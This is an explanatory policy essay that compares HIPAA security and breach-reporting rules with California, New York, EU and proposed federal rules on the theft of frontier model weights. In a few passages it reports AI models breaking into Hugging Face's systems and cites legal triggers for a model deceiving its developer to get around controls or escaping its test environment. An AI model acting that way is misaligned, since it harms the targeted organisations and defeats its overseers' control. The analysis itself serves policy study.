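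Anthem's bill suggests that a breach is already expensive enough to worry a large insurer, and that the government's fine adds little. An AI developer whose weights were stolen would not have to notify millions of customers or buy them credit protection, and people harmed by someone using the stolen model might never learn where it came from. The developer would lose its lead over competitors, but much of the harm would fall on others. This difference in who is hurt suggests that a fine would be more useful for AI developers than for insurers, if it is large enough for the developers to notice.

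### The proposal to tighten the rule

HHS proposed its revision in January 2025. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, it would abolish the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and make nearly all of them compulsory. An organisation would have to:

- use multi-factor authentication and encrypt patient data both in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions
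- divide its network into separate zones
- keep a list of its technology and a map of how patient data moves through it, and update both at least once a year
- scan for weaknesses every six months, and hire or assign someone to attack its systems as a test every year
- audit its own compliance every year

Each vendor would have to give its clients written verification every year that it had the required technical safeguards. An expert would analyse the vendor's systems, and someone would certify that the analysis was accurate. HHS doesn't say in its summary that the expert must come from outside the vendor.

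Several of these measures address failures in the cases above. The MFA requirement would have covered the portal that criminals used at Change Healthcare, but Nebraska alleges in its lawsuit that UnitedHealth's own policy already required MFA there. A legal duty might have made managers more careful. The yearly inventory and audit might have helped more, because someone would have had the job of finding a login page that everyone else had overlooked.

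Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that healthcare organisations have strongly resisted the proposal. The obvious objection is cost, since a test attack or a compliance audit has a minimum price that is a much heavier burden for a rural clinic than for a national chain. A hospital with thin margins has to take the money from something else. HHS lists limited operating margins among the reasons healthcare organisations have been slow to improve their security.

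HHS replies that the proposal mostly spells out what the rule already requires. Most software now includes encryption, for example, so an organisation would rarely have a good reason to go without it. HHS also argues that small organisations need protection as much as large ones, because attackers see them as easier targets. It would give organisations extra time to rewrite their vendor contracts. One analysis of a vendor's systems could presumably serve all of the vendor's clients, which would spread the cost.

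These replies are strongest for encryption and MFA, which are cheap and widely available. They are weaker for the yearly audits, tests and paperwork, which require skilled staff that small clinics don't have.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now projects July 2027. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) notes that the government has also reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Organisations would have about eight months to comply once the rule is final. Even on that schedule, the MFA requirement would take effect around four years after the attack on Change.

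### Did vendor liability work?

The 2013 revision is the closest thing in the record to a test of a mandate. Before it, a hospital's vendors answered mainly to the hospital, through their contracts. Afterwards, the Security Rule applied to vendors directly and HHS could penalise them. Anthem's record settlement fell under this change because HHS treated the company as a business associate that ran services for its own affiliated health plans.

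In Ignatovski's figures, vendors' share of breaches stayed at about a fifth until 2019, then rose to more than a third. That share might have fallen if liability had made vendors much safer.

The rise in vendor breaches doesn't prove the liability rule failed, because vendors were handling more and more patient data. Suppose hospitals used 100 vendors in 2013, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and 300 vendors by 2020. If the rule had halved the risk to 1%, the expected number of breaches would still have risen from two a year to three, compared with six without the rule.

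The flat share before 2020 also doesn't show that the rule delayed a rise. Hospitals' own security may have been getting worse at the same pace, or vendors may have changed nothing. The audits support the second explanation. Three or four years after HHS gained the power to penalise vendors, 88% of those it audited were still not managing their risks adequately, though it audited only 41. HHS was also slow to use the power. The first settlement it lists as being with a business associate, for $650,000, came in June 2016.

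So the vendor figures are weak evidence of whether the required safeguards work, since many vendors apparently hadn't adopted them. Measuring the effect of liability would require a comparison group, such as payroll or billing firms that hold similar data but fall outside HIPAA. If breaches had grown more slowly among HIPAA vendors than among those firms after 2013, that would be decent evidence that the rule helped. The OCR breach portal can't be used for this comparison because those firms don't report there.

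### What AI rules require

Frontier developers' safety frameworks are voluntary documents that set out how a company will manage dangerous capabilities, including how well it will protect its model weights. The company decides what to promise and can change those promises later. Any outside check happens on terms the company has agreed to.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

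SB 53 doesn't specify which security controls a developer must use. A developer could comply with weak security as long as it described that security truthfully. But it violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. A company that promises a control and drops it without saying so is therefore in a worse legal position than one that never promised it, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

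Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. Outsiders may find it hard to spot a violation because the law lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets or their own security. Developers must describe the type of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law protects some employees who report violations, and they may be the Attorney General's best source.

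The EU goes further by putting legal duties, through its AI Act, on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The Code's security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

A company that signs must first name the attackers it means to stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. That is roughly RAND's SL3, although the Code also mentions "other expected threat actors", which could include states. It must then adopt a list of controls. Many would be familiar from the healthcare cases, such as MFA, prompt software updates and a security team that responds to alerts. Others are specific to weights:

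- a register of every device and place where weights are stored
- encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs can reach the weights
- limits on how much data can leave through the software that reads them
- background checks on staff who might gain access

A signatory can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same purpose. HIPAA's addressable safeguards are similar, but a hospital can sometimes omit one without replacing it. A signatory must also justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, whereas a hospital keeps its reasons on file until OCR asks for them.

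The report is tied to a product launch, so the AI Office may learn little about how a developer protects a model it uses only internally, the kind that worries Bearman most. The Code also leaves each company to judge whether its own security experts are good enough or it needs an independent review. The drafters were worried about the AI Office's capacity and asked the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

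| Rules | Name specific controls? | Can the organisation do something else? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule today | Some | Yes, for addressable safeguards, if it documents why | OCR, mostly after a breach |
| January 2025 proposal | Yes | Only in limited exceptions | The organisation, every year, and OCR |
| Developers' own frameworks | Only if the developer chooses to | Yes | The developer, and anyone it invites |
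| SB 53 | No | Yes, but it must follow the framework it publishes | California's Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, if the alternative achieves the same purpose | The EU's AI Office, from a report due by launch |

### Fixed minimums or flexible rules

In 2013 HHS refused a request to drop the addressable class, which the requester found confusing. It said that dropping the class would make the rule less flexible and harder to apply to organisations of different sizes. By 2025 it had decided that this flexibility let too many organisations operate with too little security.

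The best argument for fixed minimums is that they don't depend on an organisation's good judgement. A flexible rule works only if an organisation understands its own risks, and the audits found that most didn't. Fixed minimums are also easier to check. Anyone can see whether a login page asks for a second proof of identity, whereas deciding whether a hospital's security was "reasonable" can take years and end in court. Fixed minimums also help security chiefs get funding for routine controls, since a legal requirement is easier to defend in a budget meeting than the probability of a breach.

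The best argument for flexibility is that fixed lists go out of date. The Security Rule has gone 13 years without a revision. A list of controls for protecting weights written in 2013 would be useless now, and one from 2024 would probably barely cover coding agents that start other agents. A compulsory list can also divert money from better measures that aren't on it. RAND's experts strongly disagreed about hard limits on outgoing data and about how few people should have access, so a regulator that fixed either number today might well get it wrong.

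Healthcare's experience supports fixed minimum controls more strongly in healthcare than in AI. OCR oversees a huge number of organisations, many of them tiny, and can look closely at only a few. The AI Office expects to oversee only a dozen or so companies, with expert staff, so it could review and question each company's reasons for choosing a different control before anything goes wrong, which makes flexibility less risky.

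RAND's experts agreed on the basic controls, and no frontier developer has a good reason to leave an administrator's login without MFA, keep no list of where its weights are, or let former staff keep their access. A fixed minimum covering these basics would cost developers little. For controls that experts still argue about, such as confidential computing, further rules could keep the EU's approach, which lets a company choose another method if it explains how that method does the same job.

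Any list of required controls would still need regular revision. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code asked for a review about every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases. HHS will have taken at least two and a half years to go from its proposal to a final rule.

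## Rules on reporting a breach

Reporting a breach promptly can limit the damage, because people who learn of a theft in time can protect themselves and other organisations can look for the same weakness. Healthcare has had a federal reporting rule since 2009. Frontier AI developers have one in California and, if they sign the Code of Practice, one in the EU. New York's rule takes effect in January 2027. The biggest difference between these rules is whether developers must report a theft of model weights even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

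### How HIPAA's notification rule works

An organisation that discovers improper access to unsecured patient data must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability of compromise. To show that, it has to assess at least four factors:

- what kind of data it was, and how easily someone could tell whose it was
- who used the data or received it
- whether that person actually took or viewed it
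- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk

Suppose a clinic faxes a patient's test results to the wrong doctor's office, and the receptionist there phones straight away and shreds the page. The recipient has to follow the same privacy law and no longer has the results, so the clinic could reasonably decide not to notify anyone. If a stranger uses a stolen password to copy the clinic's whole database, every factor favours notifying. The clinic has to keep a record of its reasoning, because it bears the burden of proof if OCR asks.

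The exemption for encrypted data doesn't apply if the thief also got the key.

An organisation must notify each affected person without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after it discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. It therefore can't gain time by not looking for breaches. The notice must explain what happened, what kinds of data were involved, what people can do to protect themselves and what the organisation is doing about the breach.

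If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must notify HHS at the same time as it notifies them. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell the news media there. A vendor must notify its client within 60 days. Police can ask for a delay if a notice would interfere with a criminal investigation or harm national security.

HHS did not presume a breach until 2013. Under its first version of the rule, in 2009, an organisation had to notify only if the incident posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. The organisation that had failed to protect the data made that judgement itself. HHS dropped the test partly because some organisations had read it as requiring much more serious harm than HHS intended.

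### How often organisations reported, and how late

Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, checked the OCR breach portal against other evidence. Starting with data from HackNotice, a company that searches news sites, public registers and criminals' forums for signs of cyberattacks, they identified 374 ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. The portal had no entry for 84 of them (22.5%). Providers reported the other 290, but 203 of those reports (70%) came more than 60 days after the attack.

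Some of the 84 omissions were probably legal, because the attack affected fewer than 500 people or the provider could show a low probability of compromise. Neprash and colleagues also suspect that some providers didn't know whether to report an attack that locked their data without removing it. The study can't separate these cases from deliberate violations.

On the other hand, the true number of missing attacks could be higher. HackNotice's sources included the portal itself, so reported attacks were easy to find. The researchers could find an unreported one only if it left a trace elsewhere, such as a local news story or an advertisement for the stolen data.

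The count of late reports may be too high, because the researchers measured 60 days from the attack, while the legal deadline runs from discovery of the breach. These dates are usually close for ransomware, because the victim notices when its computers stop working. But a hospital may need weeks to work out whether the intruders touched patient data, so some of the 203 providers may have had a legal defence for reporting late.

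Neither problem explains why the delays grew. In 2016, 17 of the 35 attack reports (49%) were late by the researchers' measure, compared with 53 of 72 (74%) in 2021. Reports that took more than 120 days became much more common in 2020 and 2021.

Penalties for reporting a breach late are rare, so a provider that does so can expect to pay nothing. Neprash and colleagues attribute the delays partly to the lack of any penalty, which is a little too strong. In 2017 the Illinois hospital network Presence Health paid $475,000 to settle a case about late notices, after taking more than 100 days to tell OCR that it had lost paper schedules with details of 836 patients.

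Ransomware locked Change Healthcare's systems on February 21, 2024, and the company filed its breach report with OCR 149 days later. The report shows that an on-time filing might have told people little.

| Date | People affected | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2024 | 500 | A placeholder, the smallest number that puts a breach on the public list |
| October 22, 2024 | 100 million | Notices sent so far |
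| January 24, 2025 | About 190 million | UnitedHealth's estimate |
| July 31, 2025 | 192.7 million | The total reported to HHS |

For three months, the portal listed the largest healthcare breach on record as one of the smallest. The industry knew about the attack from the news, so the low placeholder figure probably misled few people. A less well-known organization could use a placeholder to hide the size of a breach for much longer.

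It was also unclear who had to send the letters. Change was a vendor, so thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and insurers were legally responsible for telling patients, but most didn't know which of their patients were in the stolen files. At the end of May, HHS confirmed that they could have Change notify patients for them.

These problems should be smaller for model weights, because a developer doesn't have to count victims before it reports. It can say within days which model was stolen and whether the thief seems to have a complete copy. This is an inference from what the two kinds of report need to contain, as no developer has yet had to report stolen weights.

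### Whether disclosure laws reduce harm

The best-known test of disclosure laws is about identity theft, not healthcare. US states passed breach notification laws at different times, starting with California's, which took effect in 2003. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different dates to compare reported identity theft in states with and without a law from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

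HIPAA's rule is harder to test this way because it took effect in every state at once, which leaves no comparison group.

Disclosure might reduce harm by prompting people to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. It might also make companies more careful, because they don't want to send breach notices. The evidence for the first effect is fairly good. In a 2016 RAND survey of US adults, 62% of those who had received a notice accepted the free credit monitoring they were offered, though 44% already knew about the breach when the notice came. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company, so the commercial punishment is mild.

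Hospitals react to publicity about a breach, though not always by improving security. Choi and Johnson found in 2019 that a breach was associated with a 64% increase in a hospital's yearly advertising spending.

The 6.1% figure can't be carried over to model weights, because the people a thief might harm with a stolen model can't protect themselves by freezing an account. Any benefit from a reporting rule would have to come from developers guarding their weights better to avoid having to disclose a theft, or from warning the few organisations that can do something about one.

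### California and New York

Every frontier developer in California has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This duty applies to smaller developers too, unlike the duty to publish a safety framework. The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
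- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the danger of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a developer whose weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until it has injured someone. The law sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but on a literal reading that deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model to attack a hospital, neither deadline would apply. Most developers would presumably call the FBI anyway.

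The report can be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include how the thief got in, which is also missing from the OCR breach portal.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, within a year of SB 53's passage, the law did not cover the incident because of its narrow definition (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrowing a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours of a weight theft that increased the risk of serious harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks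 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally counted the theft, accidental release or unauthorised access of weights, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The original version also counted unauthorised use of a frontier model, which might have covered contractors' access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when they took no weights.

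The amending bill published in January by the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the state's earlier wording with California's four definitions, almost word for word. A theft of model weights now counts as an incident in New York only if it results in death or bodily injury. The state kept its deadline of 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect. New York will then require reports of the same rare events as California, but 12 days sooner.

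New York's original test resembled the one HHS used for patient data from 2009 to 2013, since both depended on the risk of harm. HHS abandoned its test because it let too many incidents go unreported. Both states now set a higher bar for reporting than HHS did, because an injury must already have happened.

There is a case for a narrow trigger. "Unauthorised access" could include an engineer who opens a file the day after a permission expires, and an office that receives hundreds of such reports might miss the serious one. An injury is also easy to define, and vague definitions cause delay. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

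But HIPAA handles trivial incidents without making reporting depend on an injury. It excuses honest mistakes and lets organizations report small breaches to HHS once a year. A state office is unlikely to be overwhelmed, because it would hear from perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while HHS receives tens of thousands of reports each year.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code, as republished by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. The five-day deadline covers the exfiltration of model weights, which the Code defines as an unauthorised person or the model itself accessing the weights or transferring them out of secure storage. The deadline starts once a company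 reasonably suspects an incident.

The Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a stolen model than for reporting a death. This makes sense if reports are meant to prevent harm, because officials can still act if nobody has exploited the stolen model yet.

A lawyer could argue that the deadlines don't cover stolen weights. The deadlines apply when the "involvement of their model" led to the incident, and a model plays no active part in being copied. The AI Act's definitions also take precedence over the Code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property. But the Code mentions weights by name, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists their exfiltration among the incidents with a five-day deadline. A company that didn't report a theft would be taking a considerable legal risk to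 avoid filing a report.

The EU also requires more information than California. The first report has to include the chain of events that led to the incident and what the company is doing in response. The company must update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Change Healthcare's placeholder would have been acceptable as a first report under this system, but the company could not have left it in place for three months.

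The questions fit incidents caused by a model's outputs better than they fit thefts. The root cause analysis is supposed to describe the outputs that led to the incident, which is useful if a chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions but not if a thief had a contractor's password. The AI Office would learn about the password only if the company included it in its description of the chain of events.

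### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically requires a developer to report stolen weights. Two bills introduced in 2026 would require it, even if the theft has not injured anyone.

The broader bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. It borrows California's four definitions but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count. A developer would have to report an incident confidentially to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of delay would be a new violation, so a developer that reported a month late could owe $30 million.

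The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. The essay, written by a non-lawyer, interprets the loss-of-control trigger as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had three days to report the Hugging Face incident.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a shorter bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. It would give developers seven days to report a theft, or an attempted theft that they thought had a credible chance of succeeding. It would also cover near misses in which only luck prevented an incident. The Commerce Department would first have to decide which developers and models the law applies to.

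Moran's bill would require the information most useful for preventing the next theft. A developer would have to report, as far as it knew, who the attacker was, how they got in, which flaw they used and which safeguard failed. In exchange, the government couldn't use the report to regulate the developer or bring a case against it, although it could still do either with evidence it found elsewhere.

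Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). For weight theft, at least, the states would lose little, since their laws don't count a theft until it injures someone.

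### One theft under each rule

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer in California discovers that somebody used a contractor's login ten days earlier to copy all the weights of its newest model. The model is large enough for every rule to apply. The developer sells it in New York and in Europe, and has signed the EU Code. It doesn't know who the thief is, and the theft doesn't appear to have hurt anybody yet.

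| Rule | Must the developer report? | Latest date | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, if the files were patient records | Yes | April 30 | Each patient, HHS, the media and readers of the portal |
| SB 53 | No | None | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | No | None | Nobody |
| EU Code | Yes, almost certainly | March 6 | The AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Yes | March 4 | Commerce, and state attorneys general who had opted in |
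| AI Incident Reporting Act, if it were in force | Yes, if Commerce had designated the model | March 8 | Commerce, then ten congressional leaders |

HIPAA's four factors are easy to apply to a theft of model weights, even though weights aren't patient records. The thief is a stranger who definitely copied the most sensitive thing the company has and still has the copy. A hospital in this position would have no argument for not reporting the breach.

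If the thief had copied only the encrypted weights and not the key, HIPAA would exempt the theft from reporting, but the EU Code's definition has no such exemption. The Code's approach seems better for weights, because the copying shows that someone got into the storage system, and the thief would then need only the key to use the weights.

A hospital's vendor has a legal duty to notify the hospital of a breach, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the reporting duty on the developer alone. If the contractor noticed the misuse first, only its contract would oblige it to report it.

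If a criminal gang used the stolen model in September to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died as a result, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would then apply. But the time limits for reporting would start only when the developer learned that its model had been used. The gang has no reason to reveal which model it used, so the developer might never find out. If it did, its report would reach the state six months after the theft, too late to help the patient.

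Under HIPAA, the deadline for reporting a breach runs from the day an organization should have noticed it with reasonable diligence, but none of the AI rules works this way. If one did, a regulator could at least ask why a developer took as long to notice a theft as Google did with Linwei Ding.

### Public or confidential reports

HIPAA makes large breaches public, but the AI rules keep incident reports confidential. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt them from public records laws, and Moran's bill would exempt them from freedom of information requests. Under SB 53, the public gets only an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028.

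Readers will probably learn very little from those summaries. A state that counts only thefts that injure someone may have none to include, even if models have been stolen. Anonymity works well for thousands of hospitals, but there are only about a dozen AI companies. If a summary included one theft, readers would try to guess which company it was, and the others would want to clear their names.

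The strongest objection to publicity is that it helps attackers. A thief who reads a breach notice learns that the developer has discovered the theft, and can then hide the file and destroy evidence. Everyone else learns that a copy exists, which they might be able to buy or steal. A detailed account can show other attackers a method that still works elsewhere, and a list of victims shows them where security is weak.

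Part of the disagreement over public notices is about timing and detail. HIPAA gives organisations up to 60 days to report a breach and lets the police ask for longer, and the public list of breaches gives only broad categories that are of little use to an attacker. A notice that gave only the developer, the model and the rough date would not teach anyone how to steal weights. It would still alert the thief, which is a good reason to delay it until investigators have finished the urgent work.

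Publicity may also discourage reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports to punish people, except for crimes and accidents, and NASA publishes what it learns without naming anyone. Moran's bill proposes a similar arrangement. Evidence from healthcare gives it some support, since a fifth of the ransomware attacks that Neprash and colleagues found were missing from a public register that the law required hospitals to use.

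Outsiders cannot tell whether confidential reporting is working. Most people learned of OpenAI's 2023 intrusion only from a newspaper. If a state office received a confidential report of such an intrusion and did nothing, customers, researchers and legislators would have no way of knowing. The public portal for healthcare breaches, whatever its faults, let outsiders discover that a large share of hospitals reported late.

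A company listed on a US stock exchange must already tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US Attorney General agrees that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. This rule applies to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The theft of either company's best model would very likely be material, though each company makes that judgement itself.

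Developers could combine the two approaches by splitting the report. They would send the details, including the method and the safeguard that failed, to the government at once and to other developers within days, in confidence. A short public notice would follow after a fixed period, perhaps the 60 days that HIPAA allows. Only an official could extend that period, since the developer has an interest in delay. Developers would be somewhat less candid than under full confidentiality, and the public would learn far less than hospitals' patients do. But a developer with a dozen peers would learn more from a few thorough accounts, like the ones that Hugging Face and LiteLLM published about their own breaches, than from a thousand one-line entries.

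### Whom to tell when nobody can list the victims

When a hospital lacks current addresses for ten or more patients affected by a breach, HIPAA requires it to post a notice on its website for 90 days or use major newspapers or broadcasters, and to set up a free phone line. The hospital still knows roughly who the patients are, but a developer whose weights are stolen doesn't know who the victims will be, because the thief could use the model against anyone.

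HIPAA breach notices are useful mainly because the people who receive them can act on them. Choosing recipients by the same test gives a workable list of whom to notify after a breach of model weights, although most of the people who can act are not the people at risk.

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The FBI, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Look for the thief and the file, and warn likely targets |
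| Other frontier developers | Check whether the same contractor or the same flaw gives access to their systems |
| Cloud companies that rent out AI chips | Look for customers running the stolen model |
| Organisations exposed to the model's most dangerous skills | Prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws sooner if the model is good at hacking |
| Customers whose data or custom models were stored with the weights | Replace credentials and warn their own users |
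| The public | Judge the developer, and press for better security |

Cloud companies may be the least obvious entry. Running a frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which a criminal gang would probably have to rent. A watermark in the weights could help a cloud company recognise the model, if the company were allowed to inspect what its customers run. This wouldn't help against a state with its own data centres.

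The AI rules cover little of this list. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, and New York's office has the same discretion. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and the police. None of these provisions requires anyone to warn other developers, who could be the next target, or cloud companies, which could supply the thief with computing power.

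Each extra recipient of a warning makes a leak more likely, and a leak would bring back all the disadvantages of early publicity. Security agencies and other developers need to know how the thief got in. Cloud companies need only a way to recognise the model, and software makers need only to know that somebody may soon use a very good tool to look for flaws in their products.
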